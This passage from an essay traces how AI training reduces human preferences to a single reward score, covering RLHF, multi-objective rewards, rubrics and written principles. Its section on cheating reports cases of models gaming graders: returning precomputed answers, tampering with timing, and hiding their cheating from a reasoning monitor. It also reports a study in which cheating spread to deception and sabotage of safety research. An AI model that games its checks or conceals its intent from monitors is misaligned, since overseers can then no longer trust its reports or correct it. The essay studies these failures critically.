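The same 0.41 could describe very different groups. All the raters might have found the answers almost equally good and chosen A slightly more often, or 60 per cent might have mildly preferred A while the other 40 per cent found it offensive. In both cases the formula treats the disagreement as noise around one shared score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and classes this as a fundamental problem, one that better engineering of the same method would not remove.

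The next stage of training can turn this small difference into a large one. Designers usually subtract from the reward *r* a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original language model. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time, so the 40 per cent of raters who preferred B almost never get it.

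In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Nathan Lambert, Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick trace the origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that costs, rewards and preferences differ in kind, and that these differences create tensions in the method's foundations. For example, an engineer's cost may measure fuel, a reward is a signal for training an agent, and an economist's preference is a person's ranking of options. A reward model learns from such rankings and outputs a number that the training program treats as a reward.

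Decision analysts also turned choices into numbers, but they questioned a client who would bear the consequences of the decision, and used gambles to measure how strong her preferences were. A reward model estimates strength of preference from how often raters disagree, so an important but controversial difference can get a smaller score than a trivial one that everyone notices.

A decision analyst would ask a client about contradictory judgments, but raters are usually not asked about theirs, and training averages the conflicting judgments together. A reward model can, however, score millions of possible answers, far more than any analyst could discuss with a client. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes richer feedback, such as corrections and comments in ordinary language, which can recover some of the lost information.

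A language model trained to maximise scores from a reward model will also tend to produce answers that the reward model overrates, as the optimiser's curse would predict. More ratings can reduce these errors, but they cannot correct for problems the raters never noticed, such as a plausible but false statement about a subject they don't know.

### One reward or several

All these methods still produce a single score. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities could arise from maximising reward. They argued that a single reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective.

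One of their arguments is that maximizing a weighted sum never selects certain reasonable compromises. Suppose a fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, a quiet route scores 0 and 10, and a mixed route scores 4 on both. If speed has a weight of *w* and quiet has a weight of 1 − *w*, the routes score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the mixed route never wins, even for someone who would hate to do badly on either objective.

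This argument applies to weighted sums, not to every single-number score. Scoring each route by its worse result gives the fast and quiet routes 0 and the mixed route 4, so the mixed route ranks first. But when rewards add up over time, summing these daily scores can rank plans incorrectly. Over two days, alternating between the fast and quiet routes gives totals of 10 and 10, while taking the mixed route twice gives 8 and 8. Someone who cares about the worse total should alternate, yet summing each day's worse result gives alternating a score of 0 and the mixed route 8. The program can rank the plans correctly only if it keeps track of both running totals.

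Vamplew and colleagues stress that separate rewards also help a program adapt when priorities change. If the baker moves to a town where noise matters more, a program that has learned about speed and quiet separately can adjust quickly, but one trained only on their sum cannot isolate the part due to noise.

Bowling and colleagues state exactly when a single reward is enough. Preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time. Suppose two possible futures are equally likely, and the agent must put a one-day delay before one of them. If later rewards are not discounted, the fifth axiom requires it not to care which future starts late, even if one is much better. The general version allows for discounting. Together the axioms guarantee that the value *u* of a history that starts with step *t* and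 continues as *h* is

*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

so each step has its own reward and discount factor.

Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose the baker wants as much profit as possible, provided that her school deliveries are late on no more than 10 per cent of mornings on average. Plan A earns £100 a day with 5 per cent late, and plan B earns £120 with 15 per cent late, so she must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether she uses her chosen plan or a third one, which earns £80 and is never late. Choosing A now averages £90 with 2.5 per cent late, and choosing B averages £100 with 7.5 per cent late, so she should choose B. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed her preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

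Contracts and regulations often set limits of this kind, so a designer may have to respect them even if the baker is being irrational, as defenders of a single reward can argue. The axioms imply that no fixed reward is equivalent to the limit, so a penalty for lateness would only approximate it.

This dispute also provides direct evidence that reinforcement learning drew on mathematical economics. Yang and Wang (2020) write in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* that the justification for maximising one expected reward is "deeply rooted" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. That justification is incomplete, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms give a utility only for a whole history. Dividing that utility into a reward for each step requires the fifth axiom. Even with all five axioms, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable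 reward exists, not that a designer has found it.

Some safety researchers now want to drop other axioms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes several utilities in strict order, with the ordinary task last, behind aims such as preserving the off switch and communicating truthfully. No amount of success at the task can then outweigh those aims. As in strictly ranked goal programming, however, the tiniest gain on a higher goal outweighs any loss on a lower one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would also allow options that the machine cannot rank, as Bernard Roy did with his airport sites. One of its conditions for a machine that accepts shutdown is "mutual preferential independence", which decision analysts had used to test whether they could separate a client's objectives.

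### Filling the gaps

Economists had also studied incomplete contracts, which do not specify what to do in every case. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function with an employment contract. Both are incomplete because people cannot foresee every situation, or cannot describe or measure what they want in it. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that someone has put in the way, even if the contract does not mention vases, because the worker knows what the employer would want and what a court or colleague would think of breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

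They conclude that a machine needs some equivalent of the norms and institutions that fill the gaps in human contracts, and that better contract terms will not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a limit to this comparison in their article on the off switch. An employee has interests of his own, whereas a robot's objective differs from its owner's only because the owner could not specify the right one. That article also cites Steven Kerr's 1975 work on rewarding A while hoping for B, so at least some of what management scholars had learned about bad measures did reach AI safety researchers, about forty years later.

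In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton doubt that preferences capture everything people value, that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, and that a machine serving many people should aim to satisfy their combined preferences. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. An AI tutor, for example, should help a pupil learn even when the pupil would prefer to be given the answer.

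This approach fits many jobs better than a reward model does, and it avoids adding up utilities in the way that John Harsanyi's theorem requires. But people may disagree about a tutor's role as much as they disagree about an answer. Developers also have to train the system to follow the standard. Most current training methods need a score, so developers face the criterion problem again when they decide how to grade a tutor.

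### Tests, rubrics and principles

By 2025 developers were relying heavily on rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used rewards for correct answers and the required format to train the first version of its R1 reasoning model, published in January 2025. The company avoided learned reward models at that stage because it expected the reasoning model to exploit their errors during large-scale training.

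Checkable rewards recreate the conditions in which wartime analysts worked best, where results came quickly and could be clearly counted. They also favour tasks whose results can be counted this way. A test can show that a program returns the right numbers, but not that another engineer will be able to maintain it.

For less definite tasks, developers use *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. If criterion *j* has a weight of *wⱼ*, and *cⱼ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, a simple rubric gives a score of

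(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *wₙcₙ*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

A rubric that adds up points is an additive utility function from decision analysis, usually without the interviews that would show whether an additive form is suitable. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that gives a dangerous dose but meets the other two criteria scores 5 out of 10, the same as an answer that meets only the dose criterion. Rubric writers can subtract points for a dangerous dose, but only if they think of it. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, needed 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 conversations.

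Other developers write down general principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of principles, then compare pairs of answers to train a reward model. Anthropic's much longer constitution of January 2026 gives reasons for its principles. Safety generally comes first, but the model is meant to weigh the considerations together instead of applying a strict order. Such a document can express more than a formula can, and people can argue about its wording. But it still has to be turned into examples or scores during training, and that step can introduce mistakes.

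### Cheating on the score

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the designer did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the testing organisation METR, describes a model that was asked to make a program run faster. The model instead wrote code that returned the correct answer already calculated by the grading software and interfered with the timing. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in less than 1 per cent on a broader set.

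Penalising a model for saying that it will cheat can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read the written reasoning of a model in training, which often included open statements that it was going to cheat. When they lowered the reward for such statements, the model made fewer of them but continued much of the cheating, which was then harder to detect. Charles Hitch had warned in the 1950s against this kind of repair, in which extra constraints are added to a bad criterion.

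In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread to other harmful behavior, but not the cheating itself.

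METR's result on the broader set of tasks shows that a capable model need not cheat often. But even at a rate of 0.5 per cent, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day would cheat on 50 of them. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than in tests, because no set of tasks can represent all the work people give to agents, and test designers can count only the cheating they know how to detect.

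In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not necessarily what they want, such as less crime. He also feared that training could produce systems that score well only to gain influence. The tests support part of the first worry, since models sometimes game their grading. They do not show how likely a larger loss of control is, which also depends on what future models can do and how closely people supervise them.

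### What remains fixed

The use of a single number is the feature of the fixed objective that has changed least. Human comparisons, rubrics and written principles all contain more than one consideration, but most training methods reduce them to one score for each answer. The objective also still comes from outside the machine, although its source may now be thousands of raters, a set of tests or another model instead of one designer.

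Few developers would claim that their reward is complete, and they often revise it between training runs. But during a run, the training program optimizes only the current reward, so anything the reward omits counts for nothing. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits the damage but does not identify what the reward omits.

Russell's proposal removes the assumption that the machine knows the objective. Ordinary reward models remove it only partly, because they learn the objective from evidence but usually give a definite score with no measure of uncertainty. In the basic off-switch game, the human's utility is still a single, stable number that she already knows, although the experience of decision analysts suggests that she may not know it until someone asks her about it.
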